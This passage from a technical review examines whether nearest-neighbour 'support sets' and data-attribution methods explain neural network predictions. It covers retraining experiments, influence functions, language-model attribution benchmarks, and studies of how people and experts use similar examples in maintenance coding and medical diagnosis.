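Such differences arise even when the data stay the same, because training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with identical settings whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. Individual predictions vary more. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data and found that the two disagreed on nearly as many test images as either one misclassified, with an error rate typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Changing only the order of the examples had almost the same effect as changing the initial weights.

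Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report their networks' test accuracy or a control in which they retrained on the full data. If their CIFAR-10 network misclassified a quarter of the test images, retraining on the full data would change about 19% to 25% of its predictions, which would account for the whole result. If it misclassified 6%, the same retraining would change only about 5% to 6%, and most of the changes in the experiment would need another explanation. As published, the experiment cannot establish that the neighbours caused the predictions.

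*LoRIF* (2026) describes a controlled retraining test on a small language model, with 50 training examples, fixed in advance, and 50 random seeds. For each seed, one model was trained on all the data and 50 others were each trained without one of the examples, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Within a seed, all the models shared the same initial weights and data order, and averaging over seeds reduced the remaining noise. A test of support sets would also need runs that remove k random examples of the same class, to show whether the nearest examples matter more than others.

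Even a controlled test could find no effect if the training set contains many similar examples. Suppose it has 500 similar photographs of red lorries. The network would probably still recognise a red lorry if any twenty were removed, although it learned to do so from the whole group. Yadav and Chaudhuri offer this redundancy as a possible explanation for the missing trend. Removing a few neighbours shows whether those particular examples were necessary, but not whether examples of their kind contributed.

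Removing more images at once can deal with this. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a method that trains many networks on random subsets of a data set. For each test image, it fits a formula that gives every training image a weight, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' weights. The test removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, some of them chosen by their distance from the test image in a network's activations. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96.

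The training images with the largest weights usually looked like the test image. The images that pushed the network away from the correct answer, which had large negative weights, were typically similar images from other classes. Influence and similarity therefore overlap, but the weights also contained information that distance did not. On satellite photographs, they were better than activation distance for finding training images from the same location as a test image.

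### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the network as it stands. Training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. The pull of an example z is its gradient ∇L(z), which describes how the loss on z changes with each weight. Without z, the remaining pulls no longer cancel, and the weights move to a new minimum. The distance they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which a matrix H, the Hessian, describes. For a new input x, the approximation is

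$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z), \qquad \Delta L(x) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(x)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

where θ₋z stands for the weights after training without z, and ΔL(x) for the change in loss on x.

For example, a model with a single weight θ could estimate the average of ten numbers whose mean is 5, one of which is 9. If the loss for each number z is ½(θ − z)², H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the estimate by 0.4, and the actual drop is about 0.44. The approximation is less reliable for deep networks, where training may stop before it reaches a minimum. H also has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so programs have to approximate it.

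Yadav and Chaudhuri compared neighbours with influence functions on only 100 test images, searching for influential examples among 1,000 training examples and letting only the last layer's weights vary. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so the search covered 2% of them and would usually have missed the most influential one. Removing the examples it found changed no MNIST predictions and 19% to 23% of the CIFAR-10 predictions, about the same as removing neighbours. Yadav and Chaudhuri attribute the similarity to the small search, but random variation would explain it equally well, because the two methods would give similar results if neither had an effect larger than the noise.

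Gradients and activations are closely related in the last layer. Let h be the activation that enters this layer and r the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The product of two gradients is then

$$\nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(z) = (r_x \cdot r_z)\,(h_x \cdot h_z).$$

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, derive a version of this formula for logistic regression. A neighbour search uses the activations but not the errors. Suppose, with two classes, that two training examples have activations equally similar to the input's, but the network gives one a probability of 0.99 for its correct class and the other 0.60. The second has an error forty times as large and so, by this measure, forty times the influence. Neighbours deep inside their own class, which are the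 most likely to produce an IK, tend to have the least influence. But an example with a small error at the end of training may have mattered earlier, since the network may fit it well because it learned from it.

### Minimum tests for similar examples

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any explanation by similar examples should pass. The first ranks the training examples by similarity to an input twice, once using the trained network and once using a network with random weights. If the two rankings are much the same, the explanation doesn't depend on what the network learned. The second test checks whether the top-ranked example has the predicted class. For the third, they merged the original classes at random into two, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. For example, if cats and frogs were merged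 into one class, the top-ranked example for a photograph of a cat should still be a cat.

They ran the tests on six collections of images, texts and tables. Average results for five of the fourteen measures were:

| Measure of similarity | Depends on training? | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, raw input | no | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| l2, last hidden layer | yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
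| l2, all hidden layers | not always | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Influence function | yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Angle between gradients | yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The last hidden layer passes the first test, but its neighbours come from the right original class no more often than the raw input's do. They may therefore share the predicted label without being the same kind of thing. Using all the hidden layers helps with this, but on two of the collections the ranking stayed much the same when the weights were random. Early layers probably keep much of the similarity between the inputs whatever their weights. Adding an early layer to a support set makes an attack harder, but some of the agreement it adds comes from the data rather than from anything the network learned.

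Hanawa and colleagues recommend measuring similarity by the angle between gradients. For a support set, however, this measure's near-perfect score on the class test is a weakness. The gradient for a new input requires a label, and they use the network's own prediction, so the search favours examples with the predicted label whether or not the prediction is right. With one neighbour, such a support set would give IK for 99.6% of inputs and could hardly ever indicate an error. Searching with the last hidden layer finds an example of another class in 12% of cases, and those are the cases in which a support set can indicate a possible error.

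Influence functions did badly because they selected the same few training examples with unusually large gradients, whatever the input. Using an unrelated picture to explain a prediction about a cat will not convince anyone, but the explanation could still be correct, because an unusual example may affect many predictions. Hanawa and colleagues did not remove examples and retrain, so their results show which explanations look sensible but don't establish whether those explanations identify causes.

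### What the chosen examples fail to account for

A list of neighbours gives no indication of how much of the input it covers. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, address this with a method called SimplEx. It tries to rebuild the input's activation h as a weighted mixture of the activations h_c of chosen examples, and measures what is left over:

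$$r = \min_{w} \Big\lVert h - \sum_c w_c\, h_c \Big\rVert, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w_c = 1 .$$

The activation comes from the last hidden layer, and the class scores are a linear function of it. The same mixture of the examples' scores therefore approximates the network's scores for the input, and a small remainder r guarantees a good approximation. In this arithmetical sense, the examples account for the prediction.

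Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on records of American prostate cancer patients and on MNIST. About five examples were enough for a close approximation. Simple averages of the k nearest neighbours were less accurate, and got worse as k grew past a small number, because they also included irrelevant examples, which SimplEx can give a weight of zero.

The remainder can also reveal unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example with six training points, the remote input (20, 0) has a remainder of 16, since the closest possible mixture is the point (4, 0). Among 100 American and 100 British patients, the remainder identified the British ones better than the neighbour averages did when all the chosen examples were American. But the remainder can miss an input that lies between the examples. The input (2, 0.8) has a remainder of zero because it equals 60% of (3, 1), 20% of (0, 1) and 20% of (1,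 0). A point halfway between two tight clusters 100 apart would also have a remainder of zero, although its nearest example is about 50 away. A distance limit would reject that point, so the two checks complement each other.

The explanation also depends on who chooses the examples. Crabbé and colleagues describe a British patient whom the network misclassified. When the method searched American patients, it found very similar cases that the network had all classified correctly, but when it searched British patients, the most relevant case was one the network had misclassified. An American doctor would have trusted the prediction, while a British doctor would rightly have doubted it. The network was not trained on the British patients, so the weights the method assigns to examples cannot measure which ones caused the prediction.

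### Similarity and influence in language models

For language models, the causal question is often which documents the model learned a fact or habit from. Searching for them by comparing activations takes little compute, and it works well for finding examples of the same type. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), this method matched test examples to training examples of the same class almost perfectly, and it beat influence functions on all three benchmarks. Like the class test of Hanawa and colleagues, this test measures whether examples share a label.

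*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of methods depends on the task. In one test, the methods had to find a few toxic examples hidden among thousands of ordinary conversations. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, activation similarity scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for the best gradient method. After Jiao and colleagues added polite refusals of toxic requests to the training data, activation similarity's score fell to 0.59. The refusals resemble the toxic examples in subject and style but train the model to do the opposite. Gradient methods also got worse and still scored lower than similarity.

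In another test, the methods had to find the documents a fact came from, after Jiao and colleagues had changed names so that matching words no longer identified those documents. On a one-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method found 50% of the relevant documents among its top fifty results, and similarity found 38%. On the larger Llama model, both found 63%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, controlled more strictly what caused each prediction. They taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, which it could have learned only from the documents that stated them. Activation similarity did poorly in every setting. They compared only the activation at the last token of each text, which may contain little about a fact stated earlier, so other versions of the method might do better.

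Gradient methods also did poorly in these tests. TRAK, for example, found about 90% of the relevant documents when a single document stated each fact, but less than 10% when fifty did. This was partly because the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. The factor is close to zero for words the model has learned well, so they add little to a document's score, just as a small error hides the influence of a well-fitted neighbour. Yu, Wang and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of relevant documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the first change by retraining on a separate benchmark with eight random seeds. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's factual accuracy by 8%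 with the usual gradient and by 40% with the new one.

Similarity can't replace gradients in general. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven language models. They tested how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Between hidden-state and gradient methods, the predictions were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not retrain the models, so the results show that the methods differ but not which is closer to the truth.

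Gradient-based results also need careful reading. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled selections of text. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under study. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is the most cautious. It presents similar training texts as one of its explanations, but makes no claim about influence and uses the heading "Similarity not causation", which would also suit a support set.

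### What neighbours have revealed

Similar examples can expose faults even if they did not cause the prediction. For example, Papernot and McDaniel used high credibility to find mislabelled digits, which a person can check by looking at each image. Not every image they found was a plain labelling error. One handwritten digit looked like a 5 that its writer had corrected to a 0, and two house-number images had the label of a neighbouring digit at the edge of the image. The same search found no mislabelled traffic signs.

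Papernot and McDaniel's best-known case is harder to interpret. Earlier researchers had found that a widely used image network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and suspected racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images from the basketball class. These images showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball similar in colour to the football in the air. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players dressed in white on grass. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, perhaps along with skin colour.

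The change in the prediction is stronger evidence than the neighbours, because it comes from altering the input. Skin colour stayed the same when the prediction changed, so it was not enough on its own to produce "basketball". But cropping also changed the framing of the picture, so it does not isolate the effect of the ball. Papernot and McDaniel searched for neighbours only within the predicted class, so the images were bound to show basketball. Seven black players out of ten may not be unusual either, depending on their share of the whole class. If that share were half, a random selection of ten would include at least seven about 17% of the time. A proper test of bias would need many photographs, edited so that only the ball or only the skin colour changes.

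Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, altered inputs systematically, by removing one word at a time from a sentence. They used Deep k-Nearest Neighbours with 75 neighbours per layer, and measured support as the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class. The importance of a word is the fall in support when it is missing:

$$\text{importance}(w_i) = \text{support}(x) - \text{support}(x \text{ without } w_i).$$

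In film reviews averaging 20 words per sentence, this method highlighted 3.65 words per sentence. The same procedure with softmax probabilities highlighted 5.79, and a gradient method 5.32. A word counted as highlighted if it had at least 5% of the sentence's total importance.

Highlighting fewer words makes an explanation easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Wallace and colleagues offer better evidence with the word "terribly", which is negative by itself but not in "terribly charismatic". They inserted it into 66 positive examples and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 7.9 with neighbour support, but 1.7 with softmax probabilities and 1.1 with gradients, which ranked it as the most negative word almost every time.

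This shows that neighbour support matches a human reading better, but not that the network itself ignored the word. In their system the neighbours make the prediction, so a fall in support directly measures a word's effect on it. An epistemic classifier keeps the network's own prediction, so if removing "terribly" changes the softmax probability, the word did affect the network, however odd that seems to a reader.

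The method also helped find shortcuts. In a data set of sentence pairs, the network had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier studies had found that certain words in the second sentence indicate the answer. Wallace and colleagues found that "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction where it appeared, which suggests that the network relied on the word instead of comparing the sentences.

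Redundancy causes the same problem here as it does when training examples are removed. If a review praises a film in four ways, removing any one of them leaves the neighbours almost unchanged, so the method may highlight nothing.

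## Use by people and in working systems

The three verdicts can divide work between a program, which acts on predictions marked IK ("I know"), and a person, who handles the rest. In 2022, Iyer and colleagues at GE estimated what this would achieve for aircraft maintenance records. Engineers describe each fault and repair in free text, and someone then files the record under a code from a standard list, such as 32 for landing gear. A fleet of 300 aircraft can produce over 1,000 records a day, and the people who code them choose the right code about 90% of the time.

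### Sorting maintenance records

The collection had about 143,000 records with 454 different codes. To make the classification easier, Iyer and colleagues kept only the eight most common codes, which cover about 55,000 records. They used 80% of these records for training and 20% for testing.

The base classifier was BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's BERT language model, with a layer of 128 neurons and an output layer added on top. In one version, only the added layers were trained. In the other, BERT itself was also fine-tuned, meaning its training was continued on the maintenance records. The support came from the k nearest neighbours at BERT's output and at the added 128-neuron layer.

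| Version | Overall accuracy | Marked IK | Accuracy of IK | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 80% | 51% | 97% | about 62% |
| With fine-tuning, k = 3 | 94% | 83% | 98% | about 75% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Without fine-tuning, the network gets 800 of every 1,000 records right. About 495 of these are among the 510 marked IK, which leaves 305 correct predictions among the other 490.

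With fine-tuning, the expert would see about 72% of the network's mistakes by reading only the 17% of records selected for review by the verdicts. But the study doesn't show that neighbours are needed for this, because Iyer and colleagues didn't test a softmax threshold on these records.

### The assumed expert

For the version without fine-tuning, Iyer and colleagues estimate that the network and an expert would together reach almost 94%. The calculation assumes that the expert gets 90% of the remaining records right:

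$$0.51 \times 0.97 + 0.49 \times 0.90 \approx 0.936 .$$

The arithmetic is correct, but no expert took part in the study. The figure of 90% matches the paper's figure for people who code all the records, including the easy ones. An expert who averages 90% overall and, like the network, gets 97% of the easy records right would get only about 83% of the harder ones right. The joint system would then also score 90%, so it would halve the expert's work without making the coding more accurate.

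The fine-tuned network reaches 94% without any expert, so it is the better starting point. If we again assume that the expert gets 90% of the handed-over records right, the joint system would reach about 96.6%. The expert would have to get more than 75% of them right to improve on the network alone.

Iyer and colleagues also treat the recorded codes as the truth, though they acknowledge that some are wrong, so "accuracy" here means agreement with whoever coded the record. If people regularly file a certain fault under the wrong code, a prediction of that code can get an IK, as with the handwritten sixes labelled as zeros, and count as correct. Iyer and colleagues suggest using the method to find miscoded records but give no figures for how well this works.

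The missing codes are a bigger obstacle to using these results in practice. About 60% of the original records belong to the 446 codes that the study left out, so the network would have no correct answer available for them. Since k-NN support has no distance limit, some of these records could get an IK with the wrong code. Training on all the codes would avoid this, but Iyer and colleagues expect it would reduce the share of records marked IK.

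### A shorter list for the expert

When a record is marked IMK ("I may know"), the program can show the expert the codes in the support set as candidates, together with the records they came from. With k = 3 and two layers, there are at most six neighbours, so there are at most six candidates instead of 454. For a fluid leak near a wheel, the list might contain only landing gear and hydraulics.

Iyer and colleagues expect such lists to make experts faster and more accurate. Whether they do depends on how often the list includes the right code, which the paper doesn't report. When the right code is missing, a hurried expert may choose the most plausible wrong one. Having experts choose a code before they see the list could help prevent this, but it would save less time.

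### Neighbours from the predicted class

Several experiments have tested whether seeing neighbours helps people judge a prediction. Participants typically see a photograph and the predicted label, and accept or reject the label. Good explanations should help them accept more correct predictions and reject more wrong ones. If people accept more predictions of both kinds, correct and wrong, the explanation has only made them more trusting.

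In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared neighbours with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the prediction. They recruited 320 members of the public, in groups of 30 to 35. Everyone saw the network's confidence score. One group saw nothing else, three groups also saw a heat map, and one also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, measured by l2 distance in a late layer. Each person judged 30 images, about two thirds of them misclassified, including some adversarial examples.

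On everyday objects from ImageNet, the group with neighbours judged 76.1% of the images correctly, against 72.4% with the confidence score alone and 72% to 74% with heat maps. On dog breeds, neighbours reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. Without the adversarial examples, the results divide as follows:

| Images | Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
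| Everyday objects | confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% |
| Everyday objects | three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% |
| Dog breeds | confidence only | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Dog breeds | three neighbours | 79.6% | 33.0% |

People became slightly better at both tasks with everyday objects. They could see, for instance, that a bee-eater lacks the blue and orange pattern of the lorikeets shown as its neighbours. With dogs, they became more trusting. A misclassified dog usually resembles the predicted breed, and most participants didn't know which details to check.

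By design, the neighbours all came from the predicted class, so they looked like the evidence for an IK even when an ordinary search would have found conflicting labels. A person who sees only these images can't use the labels to spot a doubtful prediction and has to rely on visual resemblance.

Trusting the model more can still lead to better decisions when most predictions are correct. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for natural images in their usual proportions. On dog images, they estimated that people shown neighbours would make the right decision 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a softmax threshold. People shown only the confidence score and people shown a heat map did worse than the threshold.

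A small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers also favoured neighbours, at 76.7% against 68.0% for heat maps. But it had no group that saw only the confidence score, and the researchers were not necessarily experts in the subject of the photographs.

### Marking details and showing rival classes

Two later experiments changed what people were shown. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested 709 people, about 60 per group, on images of everyday objects and 200 bird species. One classifier labelled each image by a vote among its 20 nearest training images and displayed up to five from the winning class. Another re-ranked the nearest images by comparing small patches, and drew boxes around the five best-matching pairs of patches so that people could compare them.

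Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, changed which classes the neighbours came from. Of their 60 participants, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted class. The other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes. In both experiments, half of the test images were misclassified. The results for birds were:

| Experiment | Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
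|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| 2022 | neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| 2022 | neighbours with matching patches | 86.0% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | five neighbours from the predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| 2023 | one neighbour from each of five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% |

Plain neighbours again made people more trusting, but overall accuracy was about the same as with no explanation. Marking the matching patches with boxes raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.7%. Another group saw the same re-ranked images without the boxes and scored 65.7%, so the boxes seem to have caused the improvement. The boxes had no significant effect on accuracy for everyday objects, where people with no explanation did best. However, the groups judged different classifiers that made different mistakes, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference in accuracy.

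Showing people rival classes raised their overall accuracy from 54.6% to 64.6%. They rejected more predictions, both correct and wrong, but their accuracy rose 27 points on wrong predictions and fell only 11 on correct ones. They became better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, as well as more sceptical.

Whether showing rival classes helps in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The bird classifier was 88.6% accurate on ordinary test images, so someone who accepted all of 1,000 predictions would be right about 886 times. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, those who saw only the predicted class would be right about 830 times, and those who saw rival classes about 760 times. More than about 29% of predictions would have to be wrong before showing rival classes led to more right decisions than showing only the predicted class.

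This suggests reserving the comparison for cases the support set has already marked as doubtful. In the maintenance study, about 38% of the predictions not marked IK were wrong without fine-tuning, and about 25% with it. An IMK support set also already contains examples from rival classes, so the program would only have to display them.

A program can also do some of this comparison. In the 2023 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to decide whether two photographs show the same species. They used it to compare each input with its nearest neighbour from each of the ten most probable classes, then multiplied the resulting scores by the classifier's probabilities. This raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%, but classification took about seven times as long.

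Choosing among the ten classes by the second network's scores alone gave 87.7% accuracy. Choosing by the angle between late-layer activations gave 60.2%, so nearness in that layer did not reliably identify the correct species among several similar ones.

### How people handle the doubtful cases

Iyer and colleagues assume that people are better than a network at unusual cases. Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 experiment allows a partial check of this, because they also calculated what would happen if people judged only the less certain predictions. Their k-NN classifier's confidence is the share of the 20 neighbours in the winning class, so a cut-off of 100% accepts the same predictions as an IK rule with k = 20 in one layer.

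| | Everyday objects | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with all 20 neighbours in agreement | 36.8% | 28.6% |
| Accuracy of these predictions | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Right decisions by people on all test images | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Right decisions by people on the other predictions | 70.4% | 58.6% |

People did worse on the predictions that the program would hand over to them than on the whole set. Those predictions contain more of the classifier's mistakes, and people who see neighbours tend to accept mistakes. The experiment exaggerates the problem because it included far more wrong predictions than people would normally see, but it still shows why we can't assume that a person's average accuracy will hold on the hard cases.

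Prior knowledge made a large difference. When the program handed people only the predictions with less than 30% agreement among the neighbours, they judged 80% of the everyday objects correctly but only 51% of the birds. Some of the classifier's worst mistakes on everyday objects are obvious to anyone. With the best cut-off, handing over doubtful cases raised the accuracy of accept-or-reject decisions from 86.0% to 87.2% on objects but lowered it from 87.4% to 86.7% on birds. A maintenance expert knows far more about aircraft than most people know about birds, so GE's assumption may be right, but it needs testing with such experts.

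### Similar cases in medicine

Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler led the largest medical experiment of this kind, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were qualified dermatologists. They chose one of seven diagnoses for each image, first alone and then with one of several kinds of support.

Seeing the network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses raised people's accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing similar images with known diagnoses, retrieved with the same network, did not improve it. People averaged 16.5 seconds on the retrieved images and 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and they looked at fewer of the images as the test went on.

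Readers shown retrieved images have to work out which resemblances matter, while a list of diagnoses gives them possible answers directly. In the same experiment, a list of how often earlier participants had chosen each diagnosis also helped. A support set could be presented in a similar way, for example as "melanoma 7, harmless mole 3", with the images available on request. The experiment did not test that display, so its effect is unknown.

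Simple lists of probabilities can also mislead. When Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, people, including experts, did worse than they had alone. The researchers did not repeat this test with retrieved images, so it is unknown whether similar cases would have exposed the fault.

Results from radiology are more favourable but uneven. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* (2025) tested software that finds similar lung scans. Trainee radiologists diagnosed 35.7% of cases correctly without it and 53.6% with it, but a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the software had no effect (p = 0.302). The study also cites two earlier experiments. In one, accuracy rose from 30% to 85% among students and from 61% to 93% among trainee doctors. In the other, which used the same software as the 2025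 study, trainee doctors improved from 18.4% to 33.6%, a statistically significant gain.

The comparison condition may explain part of this variation. In the experiment with the 18.4% baseline, doctors had no reference material in the first round, whereas those in the 2025 study could consult other sources. Some of the apparent benefit of retrieval may therefore come from having any reference material. Retrieval may be most useful for conditions that most radiologists have seldom seen, such as the masses in and around the eye examined in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025).

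The readers in these experiments made a diagnosis instead of accepting or rejecting one, so the gains don't show whether similar cases help doctors notice a network's mistakes.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses older experiments to separate the information in an explanation from what people can already work out. In one experiment, participants tried to spot deceptive texts, and some saw the two nearest training examples. The reanalysis attributes roughly 40% to 50% of the examples' theoretical value to information that people did not already use. It suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For a support set, this could mean showing dog owners the breeds they tend to confuse and leaving out those they already recognise.

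### Evidence from daily use

Very little published evidence comes from working systems. The GE study used historical records, and its savings are projections. The experiments with people covered a limited number of test cases, and wrong answers harmed nobody. None of them followed an epistemic classifier through months of real work, so they can't show whether experts keep reading the neighbours or start approving everything. *Mind the gap*, a 2026 review, describes a similar gap between research on image retrieval and its use in clinical radiology.

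The review also stresses that every retrieved case needs documented follow-up and a reliable diagnosis, ideally confirmed by a tissue sample or another accepted test. Otherwise even a very similar case can mislead. Many industrial archives would not meet these requirements, including the maintenance records, whose codes nobody had independently confirmed.

Errors in a working system would also be hard to measure, because nobody normally checks the predictions marked IK. Regularly checking a random sample of them would solve this. If 2% of IK predictions are wrong, a sample of 300 contains six errors on average. A rise to 20 would be a clear sign that something had changed, such as the addition of a new type of aircraft to the fleet.

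If the program stores its own IK predictions as training examples, a wrong code can support the same mistake on later records, and each new mistake adds another neighbour with the wrong code. Storing only codes that a person has confirmed prevents this. But people mostly see the doubtful records, so the store would fill up with ambiguous examples, and fewer predictions would get an IK. Adding the records from the random checks would supply some ordinary examples.
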